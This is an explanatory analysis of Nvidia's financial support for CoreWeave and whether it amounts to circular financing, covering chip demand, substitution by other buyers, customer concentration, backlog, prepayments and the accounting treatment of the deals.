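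Lenders seem to be covering less of the cost of CoreWeave's chips. Cape Fear Advisors examined four CoreWeave loans made between July 2025 and August 2026 and estimated what share of each chip program would have to return to Nvidia as sales for Nvidia to recover its cash. That share rose from about 27 percent to about 40 percent before tax. If Nvidia's gross margin is 75 percent, those figures would correspond to lenders covering about 80 percent of the cost at first and 70 percent later. At 70 percent, Nvidia's $2 billion supports only $6.7 billion of purchases, or 17 percent of CoreWeave's spending. But CoreWeave also needs more equity for each chip, which would make Nvidia's money harder to replace.

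CoreWeave had other investors. It secured about $18 billion of debt and equity in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. Nvidia's $250 million order in the public offering would be about 1.4 percent of that. In the second quarter of 2026, after Nvidia's $2 billion purchase, CoreWeave raised more than $10 billion from unsecured and convertible bonds and $1 billion from Jane Street, according to its *Record Second Quarter Revenue and Revenue Backlog Highlight Unprecedented Demand*. It added about $4.2 billion of convertible notes in the third quarter. To replace Nvidia's $2 billion, CoreWeave would have had to raise about 13 percent more from these investors. That seems possible for much of the year, though at some cost.

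Some of those investors may have invested because Nvidia had. Jane Street bought its shares less than three months after Nvidia's purchase, at a higher price, and S&P mentioned Nvidia's investment when it improved CoreWeave's outlook. The other money therefore can't be treated as wholly independent of Nvidia. But many of the lenders could rely on CoreWeave's contracts with Meta and other customers, so Nvidia can't be credited with all of it.

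Nvidia may also be giving CoreWeave support that isn't public. In November 2026, the Bloomberg journalist Brody Ford said CoreWeave had eased fears about its funding with customer prepayments and with vendor financing that was "likely from Nvidia," according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why an 18% Rally Still Leaves CoreWeave 66% Below Its Highs* (2026). Neither Nvidia's involvement nor the amount is confirmed. By then CoreWeave was also refusing to issue more unsecured debt at the yields investors wanted, which suggests that Nvidia's help had become more valuable than in the spring.

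A share of 5 to 25 percent seems reasonable for 2026 as a whole. At the top of that range, Nvidia's support would have led CoreWeave to buy about $10 billion more from Nvidia than it otherwise would have. That is a large amount for CoreWeave but only about 2 percent of Nvidia's sales. The figure for all of Nvidia's deals would be higher, because it supports other customers too.

One could argue for a much higher share by counting Nvidia's early support. Nvidia has backed CoreWeave since April 2023, and without its early investment and supply of scarce chips, CoreWeave might have remained a small company. If so, all of CoreWeave's purchases depend on Nvidia in some sense. But Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI would still have wanted computing and would have looked for it elsewhere.

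### Whether another buyer would have taken the chips

The calculation so far treats every chip that CoreWeave could not have afforded as a lost sale. If chips are scarce, another buyer may have been waiting for them. Nvidia's support would then change who gets the chips more than how many Nvidia sells.

Suppose all of CoreWeave's spending went to Nvidia, and CoreWeave could not have financed 25 percent of it without Nvidia's support. That 25 percent would be $9.8 billion of chips. If other companies would have bought nine-tenths of those chips instead, the support added less than $1 billion to Nvidia's sales. If they would have bought half, it added $4.9 billion.

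There is good evidence of a shortage in 2026. Insider Monkey's *Nvidia’s GPU Price Hikes Look Bad for CoreWeave* reported that Nvidia was raising its GPU prices by roughly 17 percent in August. Higher costs could explain some of that, but a company with a lot of unsold chips does not usually raise prices. CoreWeave said its rental prices rose by about 25 percent in July and another 10 percent later in the quarter. The company had also added about $25 billion of net new customer commitments early in the quarter, according to Fortune (2026).

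High rents are weaker evidence than high chip prices. They show that customers want more working GPUs than cloud companies can offer, which can happen even when there are enough chips. Global Data Center Hub argues that electric power was still the bottleneck. CoreWeave had contracts for over 4.6 gigawatts of power in the third quarter but only about 1.7 gigawatts running.

If Nvidia has GPUs ready to ship but its customers have no powered buildings to put them in, helping CoreWeave get a building sooner would add to Nvidia's sales, because the GPUs would otherwise sit in storage. The substitution argument, that another buyer would have taken the GPUs anyway, holds only if some other buyer has the power, the building and the money.

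Money may be the hardest of these to find. In a write-up of a panel with executives from CoreWeave and Nebius, The Information describes capital as replacing computing power as the main bottleneck. Neoclouds with the same financial problems as CoreWeave can't easily take its place as buyers. The most likely substitutes are companies such as Microsoft and Meta, which can pay for data centers with cash from their businesses. They are also CoreWeave's customers, so they might have bought the chips directly instead of renting them.

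The substitution argument is fairly strong for mid-2026. Nvidia's price increase suggests that it had no trouble finding buyers, and some of those buyers were very rich. A good part of the CoreWeave sales that Nvidia's support made possible therefore probably replaced sales to other customers.

### What changes when supply catches up

The argument weakens as Nvidia becomes able to make more chips than its customers want. Suppose Nvidia can produce 100,000 GPUs a quarter, and its support lets CoreWeave order 10,000 more than it could otherwise afford.

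| GPUs customers would order without the support | Nvidia's sales without the support | Nvidia's sales with the support | Extra sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | None |
| 95,000 | 95,000 | 100,000 | 5,000 |
| 80,000 | 80,000 | 90,000 | 10,000 |

If customers want 120,000 GPUs, Nvidia sells everything it can make, so the extra 10,000 that CoreWeave orders would otherwise go to other buyers, and Nvidia's support creates no sales. If customers want only 80,000, no other buyers are waiting, so the same support creates 10,000 sales.

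Critics and defenders may therefore both be right, but at different times. Intrator's argument relies on the shortage, so it is strongest while the shortage lasts. Nvidia would be most tempted to support its customers after the shortage ends, when it had chips to sell and fewer companies were able to buy them.

The backstop encourages CoreWeave to buy chips before it has found customers for them, so any extra chip sales come at the start. If demand later collapses, Nvidia pays for unused capacity on GPUs that CoreWeave already owns, and CoreWeave has little reason to order new ones. Nvidia would then be supporting CoreWeave's income but not its own chip sales, unless it also offered new help.

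Support during a shortage could also make a later surplus worse. Nvidia and its suppliers decide how much to produce based partly on orders. If some of those orders exist only because Nvidia is helping to pay for them, the suppliers may build more than the market can absorb. The size of this effect depends on how many customers Nvidia supports, and CoreWeave alone is probably too small to cause a surplus.

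### Whether the support brings sales forward

Nvidia and CoreWeave have come close to saying that they want to bring chip purchases forward. Their January 2026 plan was to speed up construction of more than 5 gigawatts of data centers by 2030, so the data centers would need their chips sooner.

CoreWeave's third-quarter results contain a possible example. The company took delivery of some equipment ahead of schedule, which helped push its capital spending to $14.5 billion, at least $1 billion more than it had forecast for the quarter. But it did not raise its forecast of the power it would have running at year-end, so some of the early equipment may have nowhere to run yet.

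CoreWeave spent only $9.4 billion in cash on equipment in the same quarter. The $5.1 billion difference is presumably mostly things it had received but not yet paid for. A supplier who waits for payment is giving credit, so this would fit Ford's remark about vendor financing, but also ordinary billing delays at a company that is buying very quickly.

Nvidia's support is not needed to explain the early deliveries. If CoreWeave expected GPU prices to rise by 17 percent, it had good reason to buy early. It also had customers to serve, with a backlog of $132.5 billion at the end of September, up from about $104 billion in June.

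If CoreWeave's orders fall in 2027, after the early deliveries, even though customers still want capacity and CoreWeave can still borrow, then it would otherwise have made some of its 2026 purchases in 2027. If orders keep rising, the timing of the deliveries mattered less.

### Whether Nvidia takes the risk from lenders

The claim about risk has the strongest support because it follows from the contracts. Without the backstop, CoreWeave's shareholders would bear the cost of unsold capacity, and its lenders would also lose money if CoreWeave could not repay them.

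We cannot tell from the contracts how much risk has moved away from lenders in particular. No CoreWeave lender is known to have a direct claim on Nvidia's payments, and the backstop covers only a modest part of CoreWeave's capacity. Lenders benefit mainly because Nvidia's payments would help keep CoreWeave solvent.

Nvidia's support may also lead lenders to lend more, which would cancel some of the benefit. Suppose a bank is willing to risk $1 billion on CoreWeave. If Nvidia guarantees half of a $2 billion loan, the bank can lend the full $2 billion with the same $1 billion at risk. In this example, Nvidia creates extra demand by taking on the other $1 billion of risk, which gives CoreWeave twice as much money for chips.

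Goldberg's later criticism was mostly about the risk to Nvidia. Asianet Newsable reported that on November 30, 2025, he complained of "opaque accounting" and growing commitments to prepay for cloud computing. Insider Monkey's *Seaport Global Maintains Sell on NVIDIA (NVDA), Citing TPU Competition* puts Nvidia's cloud service agreements at $26 billion at that time. The $6.3 billion CoreWeave order would be about a quarter of that total if it is included.

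Amit Daryanani, an analyst at Evercore ISI, wrote more favorably in November 2026 that efforts to secure land, power and financing were good for neoclouds. Evercore, an investment bank, earns fees when companies raise money, so it stands to gain from a healthy market for such deals. Daryanani's comment is compatible with Goldberg's criticism, because support that helps CoreWeave can still be risky for Nvidia. Kress seemed to recognize this risk when she promised to look hard at which companies Nvidia would help.

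### Whether the support raises share prices

CoreWeave's shares have often risen after news of Nvidia's support. Heer (2026), in *The Nvidia B-Plot, Featuring Magnetar Capital and CoreWeave*, quotes Maureen Tkacik's account in the American Prospect of three such rises. They followed Nvidia's disclosure of its shareholding in May 2025, the backstop in September 2025 and the share purchase in January 2026. The shares fell steeply within months of the first two rises, after insiders sold stock and CoreWeave cut its revenue forecast.

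Share prices move for many reasons over several weeks, so a reaction within hours is better evidence. On November 17, 2026, CoreWeave's shares rose 9 percent in late trading after Kress said that Nvidia would continue to support neoclouds selectively. Investors had feared that Nvidia might cut back. But Nvidia had also just reported strong results, and many other technology stocks rose that evening. The next day CoreWeave's shares fell more than 6 percent, according to AktienCheck's *Nvidia dreht den Geldhahn zu* (2026).

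The effect on Nvidia's shares is less clear. After the OpenAI announcement, Fortune (2025) warned that circular deals may give investors an inflated idea of the demand for AI. This could matter even if the extra sales are small. If investors value Nvidia at 25 times its yearly profit, an extra $1 billion of profit that they expect to last would add $25 billion to the company's value.

Investors may also worry about what Nvidia has promised. On July 27, 2026, its shares fell 4.5 percent in morning trading after reports that it might backstop the financing of a huge data center for OpenAI, according to Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026). Investors that day apparently cared more about the added risk than about the chips Nvidia would sell.

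Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, said in September 2025 that Nvidia's investment in OpenAI would "clearly fuel 'circular' concerns," according to Longport's *Nvidia-OpenAI Deal Sparks 'Circular' Investment Concerns, Says Analyst*. He was predicting how investors would react, not accusing Nvidia of inventing demand. Evercore, by contrast, raised its price target for Nvidia after the same deal.

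If Nvidia hoped that buying CoreWeave's shares in January 2026 would keep their price up, its paper loss by December shows that it failed.

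## Who ultimately pays for CoreWeave's capacity

By late 2026, nearly all of CoreWeave's revenue came from companies other than Nvidia, and two of them provided more than half of it. Some customers can pay from profits they make elsewhere. Others rely on money from investors, including Nvidia.

### The customers behind the revenue

CoreWeave identifies its largest customers only by letter. *Customer Concentration, Explained* (Sean, 2026) lists their shares of revenue for the second and third quarters of 2026, and CoreWeave reported the first-quarter shares. Multiplying each share by the quarter's revenue gives rough dollar amounts.

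| Quarter | Total revenue | Customer A | Customer B | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third, 2025 | $1,365 million | $915 million (67%) | Under 10% | $450 million, including B |
| First, 2026 | $2,078 million | $935 million (45%) | $416 million (20%) | $727 million |
| Second, 2026 | $2,575 million | $927 million (36%) | $670 million (26%) | $979 million |
| Third, 2026 | $3,661 million | $879 million (24%) | $1,098 million (30%) | $1,684 million |

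CoreWeave warns that a customer letter may refer to different companies in different reports, so Sean does not treat Customer A as a single buyer whose share fell from 67 to 24 percent. But each letter seems to have referred to the same company during 2026. Customer A's three quarterly amounts add up to 33 percent of revenue for the nine months, and Customer B's add up to 26 percent, matching the nine-month shares CoreWeave reported. If the two companies had swapped letters in the third quarter, the shares would have been about 36 and 24 percent.

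Customer A is almost certainly Microsoft, which provided 62 percent of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024. It has paid a steady amount of roughly $900 million a quarter, which is consistent with take-or-pay contracts for a fixed amount of capacity. Its share of revenue fell because other customers spent more.

Customer B is probably OpenAI. OpenAI's first contract averages nearly $600 million a quarter, and any customer paying more than $366 million in the third quarter of 2026 had to appear in the list. If Customer B were Meta, OpenAI would have to be paying much less than its contract implies, which is possible only if CoreWeave has been slow to deliver.

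The remaining customers paid $1.68 billion in the third quarter, more than CoreWeave's total revenue a year earlier. About 90 percent of the growth over that year came from existing customers, according to Sean. That growth may come from repeat orders or older contracts taking effect, but either way CoreWeave still depends on the same companies.

Nvidia is a small customer by comparison. Its payments fell from about 6 percent of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025 to about 3 percent, or $59.6 million, in the first quarter of 2026. If Nvidia is neither A nor B, it paid less than $366 million in the third quarter of 2026, including any payment under the capacity backstop.

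### How the backlog reached $132.5 billion

CoreWeave's backlog of contracted future revenue more than quadrupled in 15 months.

| Date | Backlog | How the figure compares with others |
|---|---|---|
| June 30, 2025 | About $30.1 billion | Implied by the 246 percent growth reported a year later |
| September 30, 2025 | $55.6 billion | Up $25.5 billion in three months |
| June 30, 2026 | $104.2 billion | Above the $98.8 billion of remaining performance obligations (RPO) in March |
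| September 30, 2026 | $132.5 billion | Close to the RPO of $132.3 billion |

News reports often date these figures by the month they were announced. Gerut reported the $104.2 billion in August 2026, but the figure is for the end of June and excludes roughly $25 billion of commitments that CoreWeave added early in the third quarter. The September figure also appears in the company's November 10 results notice, as summarized in Equibles' *CRWV · CoreWeave, Inc. · Documents*. The $25.5 billion increase for the third quarter of 2025 matches the "over $25 billion" that CoreWeave (2025) reported on its earnings call.

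CoreWeave's backlog rose by $28.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, even after the company earned about $3.6 billion from committed contracts, so new commitments must have been worth about $32 billion. About $25 billion of that came by August 11, leaving perhaps $7 billion for the rest of the quarter. The pace was slower in the second quarter, when new commitments totaled at most about $8 billion. Much of the growth comes from a few very large contracts, so a strong quarter doesn't reliably predict another.

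In September 2025, CoreWeave's backlog was up to $5.6 billion larger than its RPO, the stricter accounting measure, probably because RPO excluded the Nvidia capacity that CoreWeave expected to resell. A year later the difference was only $0.2 billion, according to figures in *Revenue Backlog vs RPO* (Sean, 2026).

CoreWeave may have found other customers for most of that capacity, whose contracts now count toward RPO instead. Or it may no longer expect to resell the capacity, in which case Nvidia's own payments would count. These explanations have opposite implications for demand. The shortage of computing in 2026 makes resale more likely, but the two totals fit either explanation.

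### When the money is due

Customers will pay most of CoreWeave's contracted revenue years from now. In March 2026 the company expected to earn 36 percent of its $98.8 billion in remaining performance obligations (RPO) over the following two years, 39 percent over the two years after that, and the other 25 percent, about $25 billion, by March 2033. Collecting that last part depends on customers being able to pay in the 2030s.

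CoreWeave also has to supply the computing. At its third-quarter rate of revenue, it would take about nine years to earn $132.5 billion, and the contracts end sooner than that. CoreWeave must therefore open far more capacity to earn the full amount. At the end of September, less than two-fifths of its contracted power was running.

### Why a signed contract is not proof that a customer can pay

A backlog is good evidence of demand. Take-or-pay contracts lock customers in, so they are unlikely to sign them for computing they don't expect to need. But a backlog doesn't show that customers can pay, because a company can sign a contract without having the money.

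Suppose an AI startup with $400 million in the bank signs a four-year, $2 billion contract with CoreWeave and pays the $400 million in advance. CoreWeave's backlog rises by $2 billion, but the startup still has to find $1.6 billion from future sales or new investors. If the startup goes bankrupt after a year, CoreWeave can sue but won't recover much.

US accounting rules offer some protection, because a company can count a contract only if it will probably collect what it is owed. But CoreWeave makes that judgment itself, mainly when the customer signs. A startup that seemed likely to pay when fundraising was easy could seem much less likely to pay two years later.

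The consequences of a default would depend on the market. In late 2026, CoreWeave could probably have rented the startup's GPUs to someone else, perhaps at a higher price, but in a slump it would have trouble finding another customer.

### How much customers have already paid

Money that customers have already paid is better evidence than money they have promised to pay. CoreWeave records payments for future service as deferred revenue, which stood at $8.2 billion at the end of 2025 and $7.5 billion in March 2026. *Deferred Revenue, Explained* (Sean, 2026) gives a figure of $9.7 billion for June. By September, deferred revenue was $10.0 billion, or about 7.6 percent of remaining performance obligations (RPO), and customers had yet to pay for the other 92 percent.

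That small share can be consistent with CoreWeave's statement to investors in November 2026 that customers had prepaid on 70 percent of its deals that year, in some cases for the whole contract (quoted in Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals*). The 70 percent is a share of deals, regardless of their size. If nine customers each prepaid a $10 million contract in full and a tenth customer prepaid nothing on a $5 billion contract, 90 percent of the deals would include a prepayment, but customers would have paid less than 2 percent of the total contract value in advance.

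Still, CoreWeave increasingly relies on customer advances. In the third quarter they added $2.13 billion to its cash, more than the $1.98 billion its operations generated in total, according to Global Data Center Hub. Without the advances, operations would have used slightly more cash than they brought in. CoreWeave expected another $9 billion of prepayments and deposits over the following three months, including more than $3 billion for infrastructure already running.

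If all $9 billion arrived before CoreWeave had earned any of the earlier prepayments, customers would have paid for about 14 percent of September's RPO. In the first quarter, CoreWeave moved $1.3 billion in prepayments from deferred revenue to liabilities to customers, which suggests it might have to return or credit some of the money.

Nvidia may also be helping to pay for CoreWeave's capacity. Chief executive Michael Intrator said that most of the capital CoreWeave needs in 2027 would come from customers' prepayments and from hardware partners such as Nvidia (Wheatley, 2026, *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat*). He did not say how much would come from each.

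### Customers with profits and customers with investors

Microsoft and Meta can pay CoreWeave whether or not AI makes money for them, because Microsoft sells business software and cloud services and Meta sells advertising. Jane Street, which rents computing from CoreWeave and owns its shares, earns its money from trading. None of the three needs Nvidia's investment to pay CoreWeave.

CoreWeave's customers might still decide not to renew their contracts. Microsoft, for example, sells computing to AI developers, so it would need less of CoreWeave's capacity if those developers ran short of money. But Microsoft would remain liable for the contracts it had already signed, which matter more to CoreWeave's lenders than renewals do.

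OpenAI is harder to classify. It has substantial income from subscriptions and from businesses that use its models, but it has promised to spend far more on computing than that income could cover. Smaller AI developers usually depend even more on investors.

Customers with investment-grade credit ratings accounted for 60 percent of CoreWeave's backlog in September 2025, according to Constellation Research's *CoreWeave's great AI infrastructure race*. That share presumably includes Nvidia's $6.3 billion order, since Nvidia has one of the highest ratings of any technology company. An estimate of demand from customers independent of Nvidia should exclude that order.

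| Part of the backlog, September 2025 | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Investment-grade customers other than Nvidia | $27.1 billion | 49 percent |
| Nvidia's order, if counted in full | $6.3 billion | 11 percent |
| Customers without investment-grade ratings | $22.2 billion | 40 percent |

A customer without an investment-grade rating may still be able to pay, since some private companies have no rating because they have never issued public debt. The 40 percent is therefore an upper limit on the share that depends on investors, if the investment-grade customers can all pay from their own profits.

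### The loop through OpenAI

Nvidia can also support CoreWeave's revenue by investing in CoreWeave's customers. If Nvidia buys shares in OpenAI, OpenAI can use the money to rent computing capacity from CoreWeave, which buys its GPUs from Nvidia.

The sums companies announce for such deals can be far larger than what they pay. In September 2025, Nvidia said it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI deployed new Nvidia systems. In February 2026, OpenAI announced a funding round in which Nvidia's share was $30 billion. Neither announcement shows how much cash OpenAI received, and OpenAI has many uses for the money besides renting from CoreWeave.

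CoreWeave's revenue gives a firmer limit on this loop. If OpenAI is Customer B, it provided about $2.2 billion of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. It had probably paid less than that in cash, because customers settle their bills later. At the end of March, Customer B owed CoreWeave about $360 million, equal to most of its revenue for the quarter. So even if Nvidia had supplied every dollar OpenAI paid CoreWeave in those nine months, the loop would have carried at most a little over $2 billion, apart from any prepayments for later service.

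In reality only part of it can have come from Nvidia:

**Nvidia-funded rent = rent × share of spending paid for by new investment × Nvidia's share of that investment**

CoreWeave's third-quarter revenue from Customer B works out to $4.4 billion a year. If OpenAI covers half of its spending with new investment and Nvidia supplies a quarter of that investment (both fractions are guesses), Nvidia would be funding about $550 million of rent a year, or roughly 4 percent of CoreWeave's revenue.

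This calculation can't show which dollars went to CoreWeave, because OpenAI's money is interchangeable. OpenAI could pay CoreWeave entirely from subscriptions and spend Nvidia's money on salaries. It would be more useful to know whether OpenAI could have paid its bills without Nvidia's investment. Nvidia's money made no difference to CoreWeave if others would have invested in its place, but the 4 percent is too low if other investors invested because Nvidia did. Nvidia's guarantee of OpenAI's leases in Ohio could also help indirectly by making it easier for OpenAI to raise money for other bills.

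Nvidia gets paid when the chips arrive, while OpenAI's rent repays CoreWeave's lenders over several years. A dollar that Nvidia invests in OpenAI is therefore more likely to pay off a loan for chips Nvidia has already sold than to buy new ones. Nvidia's investment leads to new sales mainly by making lenders more confident that OpenAI will pay, so they lend for the next batch.

CoreWeave has itself given a customer an incentive, which required no money from Nvidia. In March 2025 it issued $350 million in shares to what it calls a "strategic customer" under a new commercial agreement. The customer was almost certainly OpenAI, which signed its contract that month. The shares were worth about 3 percent of the $11.9 billion contract, so they resembled a small discount, except that their value would rise if CoreWeave did well.

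### Rental prices and the shortage

Rising rents make it less likely that CoreWeave's customers exist only because Nvidia finances them. Most of the evidence comes from CoreWeave itself.

Intrator said in August 2026 that near-term capacity was "effectively sold out." According to Gerut, he also said that prices for Nvidia's newest chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, were "setting new highs" and that older chips were renting at prices last seen years ago. CoreWeave's executives described inference (running a finished model for users) as a way to get more value from the company's chips.

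Management later reported third-quarter price rises of about 25 percent and then 10 percent. If the second rise came on top of the first, the total increase was about 37 percent, within the 30 to 50 percent range management gave for older chips.

CoreWeave's accounts allow a partial check on these statements. Revenue grew 42 percent between the second and third quarters, while active power grew 13 percent, from about 1.5 to 1.7 gigawatts. Some of the difference could come from higher prices, or from data centers that opened late in the second quarter and earned a full quarter's rent only in the third.

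CoreWeave earned about $9.2 million per megawatt, annualized, in the third quarter of 2026, down from roughly $10.3 million in the same quarter of 2025, based on the average power it had running. The drop does not refute management's account of rising prices, since most customers pay prices they agreed to before the increases, and some of the newly powered capacity may not have been earning rent yet.

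The best support from outside CoreWeave is Nvidia's decision to raise GPU prices in August, which cloud companies would have resisted if their GPU rental prices had been falling. But Nvidia has a stake in this debate, so an index of rental prices at many cloud companies would be better evidence than statements from Nvidia or CoreWeave.

CoreWeave said that qualified demand for its 2027 capacity was ten times the available supply, according to *CoreWeave Faces a $10 Billion Debt Wall as Nvidia Rethinks Its Backing* (Faisal, 2026). "Qualified" suggests that CoreWeave had screened out some inquiries, but the figure still includes customers who had not signed anything.

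It may also count the same need more than once. An AI developer looking for 10,000 GPUs might ask five neoclouds for a quote, and each could record demand for 10,000, for a total of 50,000. The developer might also lose interest after hearing the price. CoreWeave could therefore have far more potential customers than it can serve, but not nearly ten times as many who would pay.

None of these figures measures how much customers use the chips. Under a take-or-pay contract, CoreWeave can sell out a data center and collect the full rent while some of the GPUs sit idle. Customers who had reserved too much would eventually stop renewing or try to rent out their spare capacity, and rents would fall. Rents rose in 2026, which suggests this was not yet happening on a large scale.

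### How much of the backlog could survive without Nvidia's money

The strength of the circular-financing charge depends on how much of CoreWeave's backlog comes from customers who could pay without funding linked to Nvidia. In September 2025, at least about half of it did, counting only investment-grade customers other than Nvidia.

The backlog has grown by $76.9 billion since then. The share from such customers could have fallen to 20 percent or less by September 2026 if none of that growth came from them, or risen to almost 80 percent if all of it did. Meta's contracts of at least $19 billion, which supported the March 2026 loan, make the lowest figures unlikely. CoreWeave's May 2026 loan relied on two large customers without investment-grade ratings, which suggests the share is below the top of the range.

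Half of the backlog, or about $66 billion, is still a reasonable guess. If Nvidia's investments covered one-eighth of spending by the customers behind the other half, as in the OpenAI example, Nvidia would be funding about $8 billion, or 6 percent of the total backlog. The remaining $58 billion would depend on those customers' own sales and on other investors. If Nvidia stopped funding AI developers and those investors stopped in response, their withdrawal would be the larger danger to CoreWeave.

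## How the deals appear in company accounts

Nvidia's support for CoreWeave appears in several parts of the two companies' accounts, some of it only in the notes. Nvidia reports its chip sales as revenue. It rarely has to deduct payments to a customer from this revenue, because US accounting rules treat buying the customer's shares or computing capacity as a separate transaction if Nvidia gets fair value in return.

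### A worked example

Suppose that in one year Nvidia sells CoreWeave $100 million of chips that cost $25 million to make, and buys $10 million of new CoreWeave shares at the market price. Nvidia also promises to pay for up to $20 million of capacity if CoreWeave can't rent it to others. CoreWeave rents out most of it, and Nvidia pays $4 million for the rest, although the market rate would have been $3 million.

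| Transaction | Nvidia's accounts | CoreWeave's accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sale, $100 million | Revenue of $100 million and a cost of $25 million | An equipment asset, which becomes an expense over six years |
| Share purchase, $10 million | An investment asset of $10 million | $10 million of cash and equity, but no revenue |
| Unused part of the commitment, $16 million | A note only | Part of the backlog, but no revenue or asset |
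| Capacity Nvidia buys, $4 million | An expense of $3 million and a $1 million deduction from revenue | Revenue of $3 million and $1 million off the cost of the chips |

Nvidia paid CoreWeave $14 million, but this reduces Nvidia's revenue by only $1 million, to $99 million. The $10 million Nvidia paid for shares doesn't reduce its revenue, because the shares were worth that much. This would be true even if CoreWeave spent the money on GPUs the next morning.

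Nvidia's revenue figure shows almost nothing about circular financing. The share purchases appear in the cash flow statement, which does not link them to chip orders. Nvidia (2026) reported $42.4 billion of share purchases for the six months to July 2026 as a single figure.

### Chips and shares

Nvidia records a sale when the buyer takes control of the chips. If Dell buys them to build servers for CoreWeave, Nvidia may report the revenue before CoreWeave receives the servers.

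CoreWeave can record equipment before it pays for it. Its cash flow statement for the first quarter of 2026 listed $4.6 billion of liabilities for equipment and other property. CoreWeave also converted $1.5 billion of such liabilities into debt under financing arrangements with equipment manufacturers. Some of its supplier credit may therefore come from server makers rather than Nvidia. Nvidia generally requires payment shortly after delivery, though it gives some investment-grade customers between 90 days and a year to pay. CoreWeave's credit rating is too low for those terms.

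Nvidia bought its $2 billion of CoreWeave shares two days before its fiscal year ended on January 25, 2026. It values listed shares at market prices and records the gains and losses in "other income," which affects net income but not revenue. In the six months after the fiscal year ended, Nvidia's listed investments produced a pre-tax gain of $12.5 billion, equal to about a tenth of its net income. CoreWeave's shares can explain only a small part of that gain.

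The purchase made a bigger difference to CoreWeave's accounts. CoreWeave recorded $1.985 billion from the sale after costs, and its shareholders' equity rose from $3.3 billion to $4.8 billion in the quarter despite a $740 million loss. Without the sale, equity would have fallen to about $2.8 billion.

CoreWeave records money from a share sale as financing in its cash flow statement. If Nvidia had instead paid $2 billion in advance for computing, CoreWeave would have recorded the money in operating cash flow, alongside payments from other customers. This distinction will matter to investors in 2027, when CoreWeave expects customer prepayments and hardware partners to provide most of its capital.

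### When a payment to a customer reduces revenue

Under Topic 606, the Financial Accounting Standards Board's US accounting standard for revenue, a company that pays its own customer must normally deduct the payment from revenue, as if it had given a discount.

The exception is a payment for a distinct good or service, meaning one that the company could use on its own and that is separate from what it sold. The company records this payment as an ordinary purchase, up to the fair value of what it receives, and deducts any excess from revenue. If it can't reasonably estimate the fair value, it must deduct the whole payment. The rule also covers payments to companies further along the sales chain, so it applies even when Nvidia sells through Dell.

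Computing capacity is probably a distinct service, because Nvidia trains models and could rent the same capacity from another cloud company. The price under the backstop is secret, so it is harder to judge whether Nvidia would pay fair value. Nvidia would pay mostly when other customers didn't want the capacity, which is when the capacity's market value would be lowest.

Even a large deduction would barely change Nvidia's revenue. Suppose Nvidia paid $956 million a year under the backstop, the full amount in the even-spread estimate, and a quarter of that exceeded fair value. It would deduct about $240 million a year from its revenue, which was $96.2 billion in the July 2026 quarter alone. The adjustment would affect CoreWeave more. Under the matching rule for money from a supplier, CoreWeave would treat the $240 million as a discount on the chips it buys, lowering its revenue by about 3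 percent at its early-2026 rate.

Overpaying for a customer's shares could also count as a payment to that customer. If Nvidia had paid $2.5 billion for CoreWeave shares worth $2 billion, the extra $500 million would look like a discount on chips. Nvidia actually paid about 6 percent less than the market price, so there was no excess to deduct.

The same rule applies to the $350 million of shares that CoreWeave issued to a customer, almost certainly OpenAI, in 2025. CoreWeave should deduct the shares' value from revenue as it delivers the computing. Spread evenly over a five-year contract, the deduction would be $70 million a year.

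### Commitments and guarantees

When Nvidia signs a contract for future computing, it lists the commitment in a note to its accounts but records no liability, because neither company has done its part yet. US rules generally don't require a company to record an early loss on a service contract that has become too expensive, whereas international standards do. If GPU rents collapsed, Nvidia could therefore face years of above-market payments that were mostly missing from its balance sheet. It might have to record some of them under the revenue rule, as a discount on chips it had already sold.

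A lease would appear on Nvidia's balance sheet as soon as it began. The deal would be a lease only if Nvidia controlled particular servers for an agreed period. CoreWeave's right to take the capacity back suggests that Nvidia is buying a service instead.

A company that issues an ordinary guarantee must record a liability at the start, even if it doesn't expect to pay. Nvidia instead classifies its land, power and shell guarantees for AI clouds as credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on whether another company defaults. It records them at fair value and reports changes in that value in other income.

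In July 2026 these guarantees covered up to $3.5 billion of lease obligations, but Nvidia described their fair value as not significant. Both statements can be true. Suppose Nvidia guarantees $1 billion of rent, the customer has a 3 percent chance of defaulting, and Nvidia would recover half of what it paid:

**expected loss = $1 billion × 3 percent × 50 percent = $15 million**

Nvidia's accounts would show a liability of roughly $15 million, and the $1 billion would appear only in the notes. If the chance of default rose to 30 percent, the expected loss would reach $150 million, and Nvidia would report the increase as a loss before any default.

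The cloud companies had put $712 million in escrow to cover part of Nvidia's possible losses. Nvidia did not name the companies in its notes on the guarantees, so CoreWeave may be among them.

### Whether Nvidia and CoreWeave are related parties

US accounting rules require extra disclosure of dealings between related parties, because one side may have enough influence to get unusual terms. A shareholder with more than 10 percent of the votes is automatically a related party. Nvidia held 10.7 percent of CoreWeave's class A shares in April 2026 but only 3.3 percent of the votes, so it did not meet that test. It could still qualify if it had significant influence over CoreWeave's management. CoreWeave depends on Nvidia for every GPU, but a company's dependence on a supplier does not usually make the two related parties.

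The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sets a lower threshold for proxy statements. Companies must describe transactions above $120,000 in which a holder of more than 5 percent of any class of voting shares has a material interest. Nvidia easily meets this test, so CoreWeave must describe their dealings there. The disclosure may still leave out much of the chip trade, because CoreWeave pays Dell or another server maker for many of its GPUs.

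If Nvidia had significant influence over CoreWeave, it would also normally have to include a share of CoreWeave's profits and losses in its own results, instead of gains and losses from changes in CoreWeave's share price. With a stake of 8.7 percent, Nvidia's share of CoreWeave's first-quarter loss would have been about $64 million.

### How circular deals differ from round-trip sales

In a fraudulent round-trip sale, a company gives another company money to buy something from it, and the only real purpose of the two transactions is to create revenue. Homestore, an American property website, did this in 2001 by paying other companies for services it didn't need. Those companies passed the money through advertising deals that returned it to Homestore as revenue. The SEC and federal prosecutors later brought fraud cases against several executives.

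Nvidia and CoreWeave announced their deals, and other companies pay to use the GPUs. On the public evidence, the transactions are real, though their size may depend partly on Nvidia's help. The names for such deals can be confusing. Faisal (2026) notes in *Four Senators Want Public Companies to Show Investors the Debt and Deals* that some observers use "round-trip financing" for any deal in which a supplier helps fund the data centers that buy its products.

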